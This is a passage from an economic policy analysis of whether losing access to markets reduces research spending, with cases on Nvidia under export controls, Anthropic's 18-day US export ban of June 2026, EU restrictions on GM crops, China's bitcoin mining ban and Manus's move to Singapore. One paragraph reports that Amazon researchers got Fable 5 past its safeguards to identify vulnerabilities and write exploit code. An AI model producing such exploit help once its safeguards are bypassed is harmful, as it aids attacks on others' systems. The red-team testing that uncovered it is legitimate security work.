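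| Scenario | Fall in US chip companies' revenue | Fall in their research spending |
|---|---|---|
| The US keeps its existing list of restricted customers | 16% | 13–25% |
| The US bans all chip sales to Chinese customers | 37% | 30–60% |

The lower estimates of research cuts assume that companies keep spending the same share of revenue on research, while the higher ones assume that companies cut further to protect shareholder returns. In the forecast for a full ban, $25 billion of the $83 billion in lost revenue comes from customers who leave because research cuts have made American chips less competitive.

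ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), which names no sponsor and argues for keeping export controls to a minimum, uses a simpler method. It estimates that US companies would lose $77 billion, about 24 percent of their 2024 revenue, if they could sell no chips to China. It multiplies this loss by 17.7 percent, the share of revenue that the industry spends on research, and concludes that research spending would fall by about $14 billion from $56 billion. That is also a fall of 24 percent because the method assumes an elasticity of 1 and no diversion, so the estimate is not evidence that research spending follows revenue.

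Varas and Varadarajan describe only one real contraction in detail, that of Lucent, Nortel and Motorola, three North American makers of telephone network equipment. Their combined revenue fell by 45 percent between 2000 and 2005. They kept spending 12 percent of revenue on research, so research spending also fell by about 45 percent. This suggests that an elasticity of 1 can be realistic when companies are in serious trouble, but the study picked these three to support its warning, so they are not a representative sample.

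Nvidia's research spending has not stayed a constant share of its revenue. If it had stayed at fiscal 2024's 14.2 percent, the company would have spent about $31 billion on research in fiscal 2026 instead of $18.5 billion. Nvidia probably could not find useful work for new engineers as fast as its sales grew, but it still might not keep all of them if sales fell.

The United States restricted only advanced chips and certain customers, so neither forecast of a full ban has been properly tested. In BCG's milder scenario, which is closer to what happened, Varas and Varadarajan expected the US share of world chip sales to fall from 48 to 40 percent, mostly within two to three years. ITIF puts the share at 50.4 percent in 2024. US chip companies' research spending also rose, from about $40 billion in 2018 to $56 billion in 2024, although the two studies may not count exactly the same companies.

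Market share is the better test, since growth in the world market does not raise it. But the AI boom especially favoured American companies. Nvidia's research budget for fiscal 2025 equalled nearly a quarter of what ITIF reports for the whole US industry in 2024. Without the boom, the forecast might have looked much more accurate.

Both forecasts also cover only American research. ITIF expects foreign companies to take over all $77 billion of the lost sales, with South Korean companies gaining the most. According to Varas and Varadarajan, chip companies outside the United States spend 7 to 14 percent of revenue on research. At those rates, the new revenue would pay for $5 billion to $11 billion of research abroad. Research spending worldwide would then fall by about $3 billion to $8 billion, rather than $14 billion.

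### Suppliers without a boom

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studies US companies that had no AI boom to make up for lost sales to China. Each had a Chinese customer that the government had added to its export control lists, such as Huawei, a maker of phones and network equipment. The paper uses difference-in-differences to compare 126 of these suppliers with other US exporters to China of similar size in the same industry. The company accounts end in 2022.

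Affected suppliers' revenue fell 8.6 percent relative to the comparison group, and they employed 6.6 percent fewer people. Operating profit fell by about a quarter of its usual level. Their shares fell 2.5 percent in the weeks after an announcement, a total loss of $130 billion across all the affected suppliers. Banks also cut their term loans to these companies by nearly half and charged higher interest, which supports the demand-side theory's claim that a company with fewer customers finds it harder to raise money.

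The suppliers made up little of the loss by selling elsewhere. Over the next three years they did not gain customers in the United States, and friendly countries did not make up a larger share of their customers. They also lost unlisted Chinese customers, perhaps because the suppliers feared that those companies would resell to listed ones or soon be listed themselves. Crosignani and colleagues say that suppliers formed 60 to 68 percent fewer relationships with new Chinese customers, but their coefficients imply about 40 percent fewer.

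The study does not measure research spending. Capital spending, on things such as buildings and equipment, did not change significantly, which Crosignani and colleagues take to mean that long-term investment opportunities were much the same as before. But research spending goes largely to engineers' pay, and employment fell. If research spending fell as much as employment, the elasticity would be about 0.8, close to the lower French estimate. If it changed as little as capital spending, the elasticity would be near 0.

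Some of the lost revenue went to companies in other countries. Listed Chinese companies found new suppliers at home, and their existing suppliers in places like Europe, Japan and South Korea earned 14 to 17 percent more revenue than similar companies. As with ITIF's forecast, any fall in research worldwide would be smaller than the fall at American suppliers.

The sample may exaggerate the losses slightly. Of 156 cases, Crosignani and colleagues left out the 17 in which the supplier's share price reacted more strongly to a later listing than to the first. They report that including them makes the results less precise but does not change the overall findings.

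### Lost sales or scarce chips

Nvidia's record could mean that losing access to China didn't affect its research, or that growth elsewhere hid the effect. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, estimated in November 2025 that the Chinese market was worth about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's earnings call. Nvidia probably lost less than that, because Chinese chipmakers would have won some of the orders and Huang, who was lobbying to sell there, had a reason to give a high estimate.

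An extra $50 billion in fiscal 2026 would have raised Nvidia's revenue by 23 percent. Research spending would have been about $2 billion higher if its elasticity with respect to revenue were 0.5, and about $4.3 billion higher if it were 1. Actual research spending rose by $5.6 billion that year, so a research shortfall of this size would be easy to miss.

This calculation assumes that Nvidia could have made the extra chips. In the same month, Nvidia (2025) announced that "cloud GPUs are sold out", meaning the AI chips that cloud companies rent out. VectorShift's summary lists memory, manufacturing capacity, power and financing as constraints. If Nvidia can make 100 chips and buyers outside China want 120, it loses no sales when the Chinese market closes. But if it can later make 150, and buyers want 120 outside China and 30 inside, it loses a fifth of its sales.

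While chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell almost all the chips meant for China to other buyers. If it does, losing the Chinese market will not reduce its research much, whether the elasticity is 0 or 2. Nvidia's growing research budget may therefore be evidence that it found other buyers, but only weak evidence of how research responds when a company loses revenue.

Nvidia did not redirect all of its China supply to other buyers, however. The $4.5 billion charge was for the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to satisfy US rules, and customers who could buy better chips had little reason to want it. Nvidia could redirect future manufacturing capacity more easily than finished H20s. Losing Chinese orders for the H200 should cost less, because it is a standard product that Nvidia also sells elsewhere.

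It is less clear how scarce chips were by late 2026. Nvidia's commitments to buy from its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, which included no sales of data-centre chips to China. So Nvidia expects to sell many more chips, but its large orders do not prove that customers are still waiting for chips.

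To tell the two explanations apart, economists would need to compare Nvidia with a company that sells to the same AI customers but never relied on China. If that company's research grew faster than Nvidia's after April 2025, the boom probably hid harm to Nvidia's research; otherwise, losing access probably mattered little. AMD, Nvidia's closest American rival, is a poor choice because it faces the same export controls.

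The comparison would also need data on delivery times and prices outside China. If other buyers took the chips that Chinese companies would have bought, their waiting times should have shortened while Nvidia's total sales held steady. If chips were plentiful, total sales should have been lower by roughly the amount of the lost Chinese orders. The comparison would have to continue after supply caught up with demand, because a chip designer starts research years before it sells the product, and a shortage in 2025 may be over by the time the product goes on sale.

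## Anthropic's 18 days under an export ban in June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, from giving any foreign national access to its two newest products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by turning both models off for everyone. It lost every buyer of the two models in one evening, whereas Nvidia lost its Chinese buyers over several years. The order lasted until 30 June. This is the closest case so far to a frontier developer losing market access, and Anthropic published detailed accounts a few months later because it was about to sell shares to the public.

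### The order and how it ended

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, only three days earlier. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general sale and refused requests that might help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was limited to a small group of partners, who could use it to find and fix weaknesses in computer systems.

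According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered everyone abroad and foreigners living in the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so American customers lost access too. The company kept selling its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

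The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor problem, because every other model the company tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

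Anthropic changed its product anyway, training a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the Amazon method more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to models that matter for national security, tell them quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, provide staff and compute for joint security research, and work on a common industry standard. Some of these commitments continued existing work. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to the commitments.

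Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June. The order ended four days later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

The government imposed the ban through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports and doesn't require a general rule. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the letter cited two powers. One comes from a 2018 law that allows interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

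The Commerce Department had never used these powers to control access to an AI model. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised that using software over the internet was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. Mayer Brown found no precedent for applying the military intelligence rule to every foreigner. If courts accept its reading of these powers, the government could send a letter to cut off foreign customers of almost any American AI service.

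### Revenue and compute after the order

Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 2 November and added results up to the end of September. The figures below come from Franzen's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026), Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), and Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*, which draws on the amended prospectus. Some figures for the first two quarters are calculated from half-year totals and ratios.

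| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure spending | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7bn | about $3.4bn | $1.7bn loss |
| April–June | $11.6bn | about $5.6bn | $1.0bn profit |
| July–September | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | $0.6bn loss |

All 18 days of the order fell in the second quarter, when revenue more than doubled. Growth slowed to 47 percent in the third quarter, but Fable 5 was back on sale from the first day, so the order can't have directly reduced that quarter's sales.

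Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slowdown on customers' dislike of several of Anthropic's models, some customers' objections to how long it kept data from Fable, and a strong new competitor from OpenAI. Anthropic also estimated that its price cuts had lowered third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. The order may still have contributed a little, because customers who switched in June may not have come back and the stricter classifier made Fable 5 more annoying to use for ordinary programming.

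Neither Sacra nor press coverage of the prospectus gives a figure for revenue lost to the order. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion in July. At that rate, a generous upper limit on the loss is $3.2 billion, which assumes Anthropic would have earned nothing for all 18 days.

The true loss must have been much smaller, since Anthropic lost only two models that it had barely begun to sell. If Fable 5 would have brought in a fifth of revenue, and Anthropic kept half of that because customers used its older models instead, it would have lost about $320 million, or less than 3 percent of the quarter's revenue.

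How much revenue Anthropic kept depends partly on prices. Later in 2026, it charged 2.5 times as much for Fable 5.1 as for Opus 5.5 for the same amount of text. If the gap was similar in June, a customer who moved the same work from Fable to Opus would have paid 60 percent less. But Anthropic was short of compute. Franzen reports that it had sought more than cloud companies were willing to supply. It could therefore probably use the chips that had been running Fable 5 to serve other customers, and scarcity would have limited the loss, as it did for Nvidia.

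Anthropic's compute spending rose by more than 75% from the second quarter to the third. About $5 billion of the third-quarter total went on short-term capacity, which costs more, and this expense was largely why Anthropic went from a profit to a loss. The company was paying extra to get more compute a few weeks after the government had turned off its best models, which suggests that the order didn't make it cautious. But the total includes the compute that serves customers, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic spent on research.

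### Cash and commitments

A company with little money might have had to react even to a small loss. But Anthropic had announced a $65 billion funding round on 28 May, two weeks before the order, at a valuation of $965 billion. A loss of $3.2 billion, the impossible worst case, would be about a twentieth of that round.

Anthropic also hardly needed the new money to get through the summer. At the end of September it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and could borrow another $14.8 billion. Its operations had generated $6.6 billion in cash since January. The prospectus reports a net loss of $104 billion for those nine months, but most of that is an accounting effect of Anthropic's rising value, which made its convertible notes more valuable too.

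Anthropic's future bills are much larger than its savings. It has committed to pay about $895 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. About half is due before 2031, including $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027. According to AdValorem's investor note *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), roughly $214 billion of the total is conditional or can be canceled by Anthropic. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

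Customers have promised far less in return. Usage fees make up 79 percent of revenue, and many customers have no long-term contract. In February, Amodei described this danger of ordering compute for revenue that might not arrive.

If a market closure lasted, Anthropic might have to cut research by a larger percentage than its revenue had fallen, because it could not cancel most of its compute and missed payments on some contracts could trigger defaults on others. The 18-day ban did not come close to forcing such cuts, because Anthropic had nearly twice the cash it needed to cover the next year's commitments.

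### How investors reacted

Anthropic was preparing to go public when the order came, and had submitted a draft prospectus to regulators on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026). By 16 June, Fortune (2026) was describing a new risk for investors, that the government might switch off the company's flagship product overnight.

The price evidence from June is weak. Feedbagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown* reports a 3.7 percent fall in the price of a contract that let traders bet on Anthropic's value before its IPO. Traders had only about $8.6 million in open positions, so a few of them could have moved the price.

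FutureSearch, a forecasting company, re-ran its financial model of Anthropic during the ban and again afterwards. Its central forecast for Anthropic's stock market value stayed near $1.1 trillion throughout, while its pessimistic forecast was about $627 billion during the ban and recovered towards $720 billion once the government lifted it. This is one forecaster's judgement rather than a market price, but it is sensible to think that the likely loss from the ban was small and that the main concern was that something much worse might follow.

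The share sale went ahead. On 18 November, Anthropic set the price at $83 a share and offered 980 million shares, including 956 million it was selling itself, which would raise about $79 billion for the company before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Krudy (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* that the expected range had been $70 to $78 and that the final price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. Trading began on the Nasdaq the next day. The shares closed at just over $97 even though US share indexes had hit seven-month lows, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

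The order did not stop Anthropic from raising more money than ever, at a much higher valuation than in May. Investors might still pay less if a market closed, because they bought these shares after the ban had ended, when the price reflected only the chance of another one. Suppose a market supplied a third of Anthropic's expected profits. Losing it permanently would reduce what investors were willing to pay by a third, but a 3 percent chance of losing it would reduce that amount by only 1 percent, which nobody could detect in a share that rose 17 percent on its first day.

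The prospectus does mention the order. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report on a version that predates the public filing, says Anthropic warned of similar actions in future and of "significant reputational harm". The company's warning of "material revenue losses" refers to a separate dispute, in which Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Zhou's *The China Clause* (2026) notes another warning, that new US or Chinese rules could narrow the company's market. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers expected.

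### Customers and foreign governments

At least one customer went to court. Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, asked a judge to strike down the order, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers.

Other customers could have moved to a rival quite easily. Sacra notes that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new models come out. It is unclear how many did so because of the order, but Anthropic's annualized revenue still rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October.

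Even less is known about how foreign governments reacted, though they had reason to be annoyed. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and the order then barred British users along with all other foreign users. Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), an entry in a database of trade policies, classes the order as "certainly harmful".

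The export ban gave governments that worry about depending on American AI a concrete example of the risk. If some respond by funding their own models, the ban could eventually cost Anthropic more than it lost in June, though that would take years to show up in its sales.

### A weak test of the demand-side theory

In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the policy expert Dean Ball speculated that people who fear AI poses an existential risk, perhaps including some at Anthropic, might welcome the order because it could slow development. Anthropic's accounts show no sign of a slowdown, but they probably wouldn't show one even if the demand-side theory were right. A loss of $320 million is about 0.5 percent of a year's revenue at July's rate. With an elasticity of 2, towards the high end of estimates from other industries, research would fall by about 1 percent. That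 drop would be too small to detect in a company whose compute spending grew by more than 75 percent in one quarter.

The order was also not much like the closing of a foreign market, because Anthropic lost its American customers for these models too. It couldn't make up for lost foreign sales of Fable 5 by selling more at home, which should make the loss larger than under a ban that affected only foreigners. With more notice, or under a longer ban, Anthropic could have built a way to check nationality and kept its American sales.

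Comparing Anthropic with its rivals wouldn't solve the problem. Mayer Brown notes that on 26 June another AI developer limited the release of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. If investors thought the government might restrict any frontier developer, the order could have made them more cautious about all of these companies, and a difference-in-differences comparison would miss that shared effect.

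The order could also have slowed research even if Anthropic had lost no sales. Its foreign employees could not use either model for two weeks, until the government exempted them for Mythos 5 on 26 June. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus as putting AI that helps build better AI at the core of the company's business plan. Locking some staff out of the best model may therefore have delayed research more than the lost revenue did, and this would not happen if a country simply stopped buying Claude.

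The clearest change was in the direction of research. Within 18 days, Anthropic had built a new safeguard and promised staff and compute for security work with the government. It has not published how much compute it promised, or whether any of it would otherwise have gone to training more capable models. Anthropic still had plenty of money when it made these promises, and it made them to the government that could lift the ban. A foreign government that closed its own market could bargain in the same way, but it could offer only access to that country's customers.

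## Whether developers would move to another country

A developer that loses a market might consider moving its research, staff, computing or legal seat to another country. Whether that would help depends mostly on what the law restricts. If a country bans the sale of an AI model, moving abroad would not let the developer sell it there. But if the country bans only the model's development, the developer could build it elsewhere and keep supplying its old customers.

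A developer can avoid a country's rules on producing AI by doing the work elsewhere, but moving doesn't help with rules on selling it, which apply to every seller wherever it does its research. A Californian developer that moved to Singapore still couldn't sell advanced AI in a country that bans its sale.

An import ban falls in between, because it depends on where a product comes from. A developer could avoid the ban by moving into the closed bloc, if the bloc allowed the research. The middle-power agreement probably wouldn't allow the research, since it is meant to stop everyone, including its own members, from developing superintelligence.

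### Europe's near-closure to modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose genes scientists have altered in a laboratory, for example to help them survive a weedkiller. To sell a GM crop in the EU, a company must test it in field trials and then get approval. According to a Nature Biotechnology report reposted by the campaign site GMWatch, the EU gave its last approval for planting in October 1998. In June 1999, environment ministers from five countries agreed to block new approvals until the EU had a stricter law, and the block lasted until 2004.

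The European market for GM crops never closed completely, because products approved earlier stayed legal, but farmers there planted very little. *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004) mentions 25,000 hectares of insect-resistant maize in Spain, when the world total for GM crops was 58.7 million hectares.

Europe's block on genetically modified crops applied to sales, and companies could still run field trials. Yet the number of trials they reported to the authorities fell by 76 percent between 1998 and 2001, to 61. American trials stayed close to their peak, which the European Commission's *GMO Field Trials in Europe and Worldwide* (2008) puts at 1,141 in 2002.

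Field trials of crops are unusually sensitive to rules on selling the crop, because companies run them largely to support an application for approval. Companies also do some of the work close to their future customers, because a crop has to suit the local soil and weather. By contrast, a frontier AI model trained once can serve customers everywhere, and only a small part of the work, such as adapting the model to a language or a local law, belongs to a particular market. A bloc that stopped buying AI would probably lose that small part, and most blocs host little frontier research that could leave.

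Besides blocked sales, very low public acceptance contributed to the fall in trials, according to CORDIS's *Strong decrease in field trials with genetically modified plants in the EU*, which describes a survey for the European Commission. Vandals wrecked many trials. Companies also favoured some countries over others, although approval rules were the same across the EU. Spain hosted about 43 percent of the trial activity notified under the EU's new law by the end of 2007, counting each site once for every year it ran.

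The number of trials recovered only partly after the block ended. Companies gave notice of 111 trials in 2007, compared with 264 in 1997. Of the 111, 31 were in countries that had joined the EU since 2004.

It is harder to tell how much research the companies gave up and how much they moved elsewhere. GMWatch's repost mentions a survey in which two-thirds of large companies had cancelled at least one GM project since the approvals stopped. But one project is a small part of a large company's research, and the company may have spent the money on another crop or in another country.

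### BASF's move to North Carolina

The German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant science division from Limburgerhof, Germany, to Raleigh, North Carolina. When it announced the move in January 2012, it also said it would stop developing products meant only for European farmers. Potato Business' *BASF to concentrate plant biotechnology activities on main markets in America* quotes board member Stefan Marcinowski, who blamed a lack of acceptance among European consumers, farmers and politicians.

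Most of the division's staff stayed where they were. TechNewsLit reported that BASF planned to transfer 123 positions, cut 78 and close two sites in Germany and Sweden, but keep its laboratories in Berlin and Ghent. The division had about 840 employees (BASF (2012)), so the changes affected roughly a quarter of them. Food Logistics' *BASF Moving Plant Science HQ to RTP* puts Europe's loss at 140 positions. If that figure includes the 78 cuts, only 62 of the transferred positions left Europe.

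The move did not reopen the European market. BASF stopped selling Amflora, a potato with altered starch that it had developed for Europe, and a year later it stopped seeking approval for its other European potatoes (BASF (2013)). It diverted its efforts to farmers in the Americas, who were already its main customers, but it could have sold to them from Limburgerhof without moving.

Moving helped BASF with production problems. A BASF spokesperson told Food Logistics that protests in Europe had involved "a touch of violence" and that the company would not accept a threat to its employees' safety. BASF could also run its field trials in the United States. Drug companies also seem to prefer to invest in countries with more favorable rules, even though they can sell in the other countries wherever they invest.

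The timing also suggests that a closed market pushes research out slowly. BASF's plant science division had been in North Carolina since 1998, the year the European approvals stopped, but BASF didn't move the division's headquarters there until 2012. It still had a large research staff in Europe in 2016, when it announced that it would cut about 350 of its 700 jobs in plant biotechnology research, including 180 in Europe and 140 in North America (BASF (2016)). It attributed the cuts to the technical difficulty of some projects. One of the projects it ended was fungus-resistant maize, which it had added in 2013 when it dropped the European potatoes.

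### Whether the world lost crop research

If research had only moved from Europe to America, the world total would not have changed. The main evidence of a worldwide loss is a 2009 study in Nature Biotechnology by Gregory Graff, David Zilberman and Alan Bennett. They traced 558 innovations meant to improve the crop itself, such as better nutrition or slower ripening. According to *Regulatory Woes Blocked Flow of Agbiotech Innovations*, a press release from Bennett's university, UC Davis, this work levelled off around 1998 and then declined. The researchers had expected it to grow through the 1990s as products reached the shops.

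Zilberman said the decline was most closely linked to Europe's halt in approvals and its influence on regulators elsewhere. The timing fits his explanation, but some caution is warranted because the Council for Biotechnology Information, an industry group, paid for part of the study.

However, crops with benefits for farmers, such as resistance to insects, moved through development fairly quickly in the same years, even though Europe had blocked new approvals for those too. A closed market alone should have held back both kinds of crop. Crops with benefits for shoppers also cost more to handle, because a farmer who grows a more nutritious maize has to keep it apart from ordinary maize all the way to the buyer to earn a higher price. Weedkiller-resistant maize is worth growing even if it is mixed with other maize after harvest.

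In Lheureux and Menrad's data, trials of quality traits made up a shrinking share of European trials from about 1995, so it is hard to blame the trend on Europe's halt in 1998. Such trials declined in the United States as well, though that decline could still have a European cause, because American farmers export and may avoid a crop that Europeans will not buy.

Research spending gives a broader picture. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Research Investments and Market Structure*, from the US agriculture department, estimates what private companies worldwide spent on farm research, in billions of 2006 dollars:

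| Research on | 1994 | 1998 | 2002 | 2006 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop seed and biotechnology | 1.46 | 2.08 | 2.22 | 2.37 | 3.48 |
| Crop protection chemicals | 2.97 | 3.18 | 2.33 | 2.63 | 2.91 |
| Farm machinery | 1.19 | 1.41 | 1.27 | 1.47 | 2.23 |

Research spending on seed and biotechnology grew by 42 percent from 1994 to 1998, by only 14 percent from 1998 to 2006, and by 46 percent from 2006 to 2010. Growth slowed sharply after Europe stopped approving GM crops, but spending did not contract. Research spending on chemicals and machinery fell between 1998 and 2002, which suggests that the whole farm supply industry was in a downturn. Seed research did better than either, although it was the only one of the three directly affected by Europe's halt on approvals.

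The figures include ordinary plant breeding, so GM research could have fallen even as the total rose. Even so, the strong growth after 2006 came while European farmers still planted very few GM crops. Growth in other markets seems to have mattered more than the loss of Europe, much as it did for Nvidia after the company lost China.

*Removing politics from innovations that improve food security* reports that Europe's share of world investment in agricultural research fell from a third in the mid-1990s to less than 10 percent in 2013, and blames European regulation for driving billions of euros abroad. But a falling share can exaggerate how much investment moved. If world spending doubled from 100 to 200 while Europe's share fell from a third to a tenth, European spending would fall from 33 to 20. Spending elsewhere would grow by 113, and at most 13 of that could have moved from Europe. These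 figures also cover all agricultural research, so GM rules can explain only part of the change.

The crop evidence therefore points more to a change in what companies researched and where than to a fall in the amount of research. Companies invested less in crops to be grown or sold in Europe and more in maize and soybeans for the Americas.

### China's ban on bitcoin mining

In June 2021 the Chinese government banned bitcoin mining, in which computers compete to record transactions in the digital currency and receive new coins as a reward. The ban applied to production, and miners earn the same coins wherever their machines are, so a miner who left China lost no customers.

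The effect was immediate but short. *Bitcoin mining* (2022), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, reports that the network's total computing power fell to 57 exahashes per second (a measure of how many guesses the machines make) on 27 June. By 21 December it was back to 194, close to the level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248. If it recovered steadily, the network lost about a third of its computing between June and December, equivalent to two months' work.

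Much of the new capacity went to the United States, whose share of the world total rose from 11 percent in January 2021 to 35 percent in August. Part of that increase came before the ban. Kazakhstan had 18 percent in August, but power cuts, an internet shutdown and higher taxes soon made it less attractive.

Relocation explains only part of the recovery. In the Cambridge data, China's share of world mining was zero in July and August, then 22 percent in September. Nobody could have built that many hidden sites in a month. The researchers think that many miners had never stopped, and had disguised their location by routing their connections through other countries. In January 2022, seven months after the government banned mining, China still had 21 percent of the world's capacity.

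In the reported figures, China's return accounts for about 60 percent of the growth in world capacity between August and January, and the United States accounts for nearly all the rest. Hidden mining probably contributed less than that, because some of the machines that reappeared in China in September had already been counted in August under another country. Still, people can clearly evade a rule on production by breaking it at home as well as by moving abroad.

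Bitcoin's design also encourages a fast recovery, because the network hands out roughly the same number of coins however many machines take part. If half the machines switch off, each of the others soon earns about twice as many coins, which gives their owners a reason to buy more machines. A ban on AI research in one country would help developers elsewhere in a similar but weaker way, by leaving them with fewer rivals.

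### Manus moves to Singapore

Manus, a Chinese start-up, is the best-documented case of an AI company relocating. It sells an AI agent, software that carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports. Manus was never a frontier developer, but its case is a good test of how much control a home government can keep over a company that leaves.

In mid-2025 the start-up behind Manus, which had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, moved its headquarters and core employees to Singapore and laid off staff in China. Entrepreneur's *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* points to US limits on American investment in Chinese AI companies and Chinese efforts to stop founders from moving their businesses abroad, both of which the company hoped to avoid by becoming Singaporean. Access to customers seems not to have been the main reason for the move.

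This seemed to work for a few months. In December 2025 Meta, the American owner of Facebook, bought Manus for around $2 billion and said Manus would close its remaining operations in China. Chinese officials quickly said they would review the sale, noting that the company still relied on Chinese talent and technology (Fortune (2026)). In March 2026 they called the two founders to Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country, according to Quartz (2026). On 27 April the government ordered the companies to undo the sale (Caixin, *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026)).

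Meta complied, and at the start of June it cut Manus and its staff off from Meta's internal data systems (The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026)). In August Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete some customers' data from its months under Meta (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026)).

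The law firm O'Melveny notes that the Chinese order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company. It concludes that a company cannot protect itself by changing its legal seat if its technology, founders or research came from China or still have ties there. Duncan Clark, an adviser to Chinese technology companies, said "if you start in China, you stay in China" (IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*).

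Manus's employees kept working in Singapore throughout, and the company still exists there, but it could not sell itself to an American buyer without China's consent. The Chinese government's power over the founders probably mattered more than any legal theory about where the company belonged, and that power depended on the founders going to Beijing when officials asked.

### Threats to leave Europe and California

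American developers have sometimes threatened to leave places with strict rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, which legislators were still drafting. Within days he said OpenAI had no plans to leave, and it later opened offices in Dublin and Paris. The AI Act covers any company that sells AI in the EU, wherever it is based. Altman was therefore threatening to give up the European market, since moving staff elsewhere would not have exempted OpenAI from the law.

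In 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models, could lead companies to leave the state. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, replied that this made no sense, because the bill would apply to any company doing business in California. A developer that moved to Texas would have faced the same duties unless it also gave up its Californian customers. The governor vetoed the bill, so nobody found out whether companies would have left. California passed a milder AI safety law in 2025, and both OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco.

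These threats are weak evidence of what developers would do, because a company that opposes a law has an obvious reason to make them and doesn't have to follow through. When developers have faced a strict rule on sale, they have more often changed a product or held it back. OpenAI changed ChatGPT to restore access in Italy about a month after the country's privacy regulator restricted it in 2023. Meta said in 2024 that it would not release some of its new models in the EU, but neither company moved its research.

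### What holds a frontier developer in place

Moving to another country would be much harder for a frontier AI developer than for a bitcoin miner. Mining machines work independently, so their owner can ship them to wherever electricity is cheap and switch them on. A frontier model needs a huge number of chips with fast connections between them. According to Amodei, the data centres that house these chips take one to two years to build and reserve. If a ban stopped a developer's training completely, and its capacity then recovered steadily over 18 months in another country, the developer would lose about nine months of work.

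A developer that moved to another country would have to keep paying for much of its old computing capacity, because a company like Anthropic cannot cancel most of its compute contracts. Some contracts might let the developer use chips in the new country instead, but only if the cloud provider had spare ones there.

A company can move its staff or legal seat without moving its chips, because researchers can use a distant data centre over the internet. Such a move would be enough to escape a high tax or a rule about who may own a developer, but a ban on large training runs would still apply to the chips left in the country.

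Export law is another obstacle. A developer leaving the United States would need to take its models with it, and the government could try to stop that with the export powers it used against Anthropic in June 2026. The government would have an especially strong reason to do so if the developer were leaving to escape a safety law. The developer could train new models abroad, but it would lose part of its lead.

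Staff may be the hardest thing to replace. Many researchers have families and homes near their current office, and rival developers nearby would gladly hire anyone who did not want to move. But a frontier developer has far fewer key researchers than BASF or Merck has laboratory workers, and can pay each of them much more to move. Some researchers already work in offices abroad, which could grow.

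Investors drew Manus out of China, but they would probably give an American developer less reason to move. The United States already has the deepest market for venture capital, and Anthropic listed its shares there. A foreign company can also list in New York, so a developer with American investors does not strictly have to stay in the United States. Those investors would mainly object to the cost and delay of moving.

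None of this makes relocation impossible. It does mean that a developer would need a strong reason to attempt it, and a rule on sale gives it almost none:

| Restriction | What a developer gains by moving | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| A country refuses to buy advanced AI from anyone | No access to that country's buyers | GM crops in Europe |
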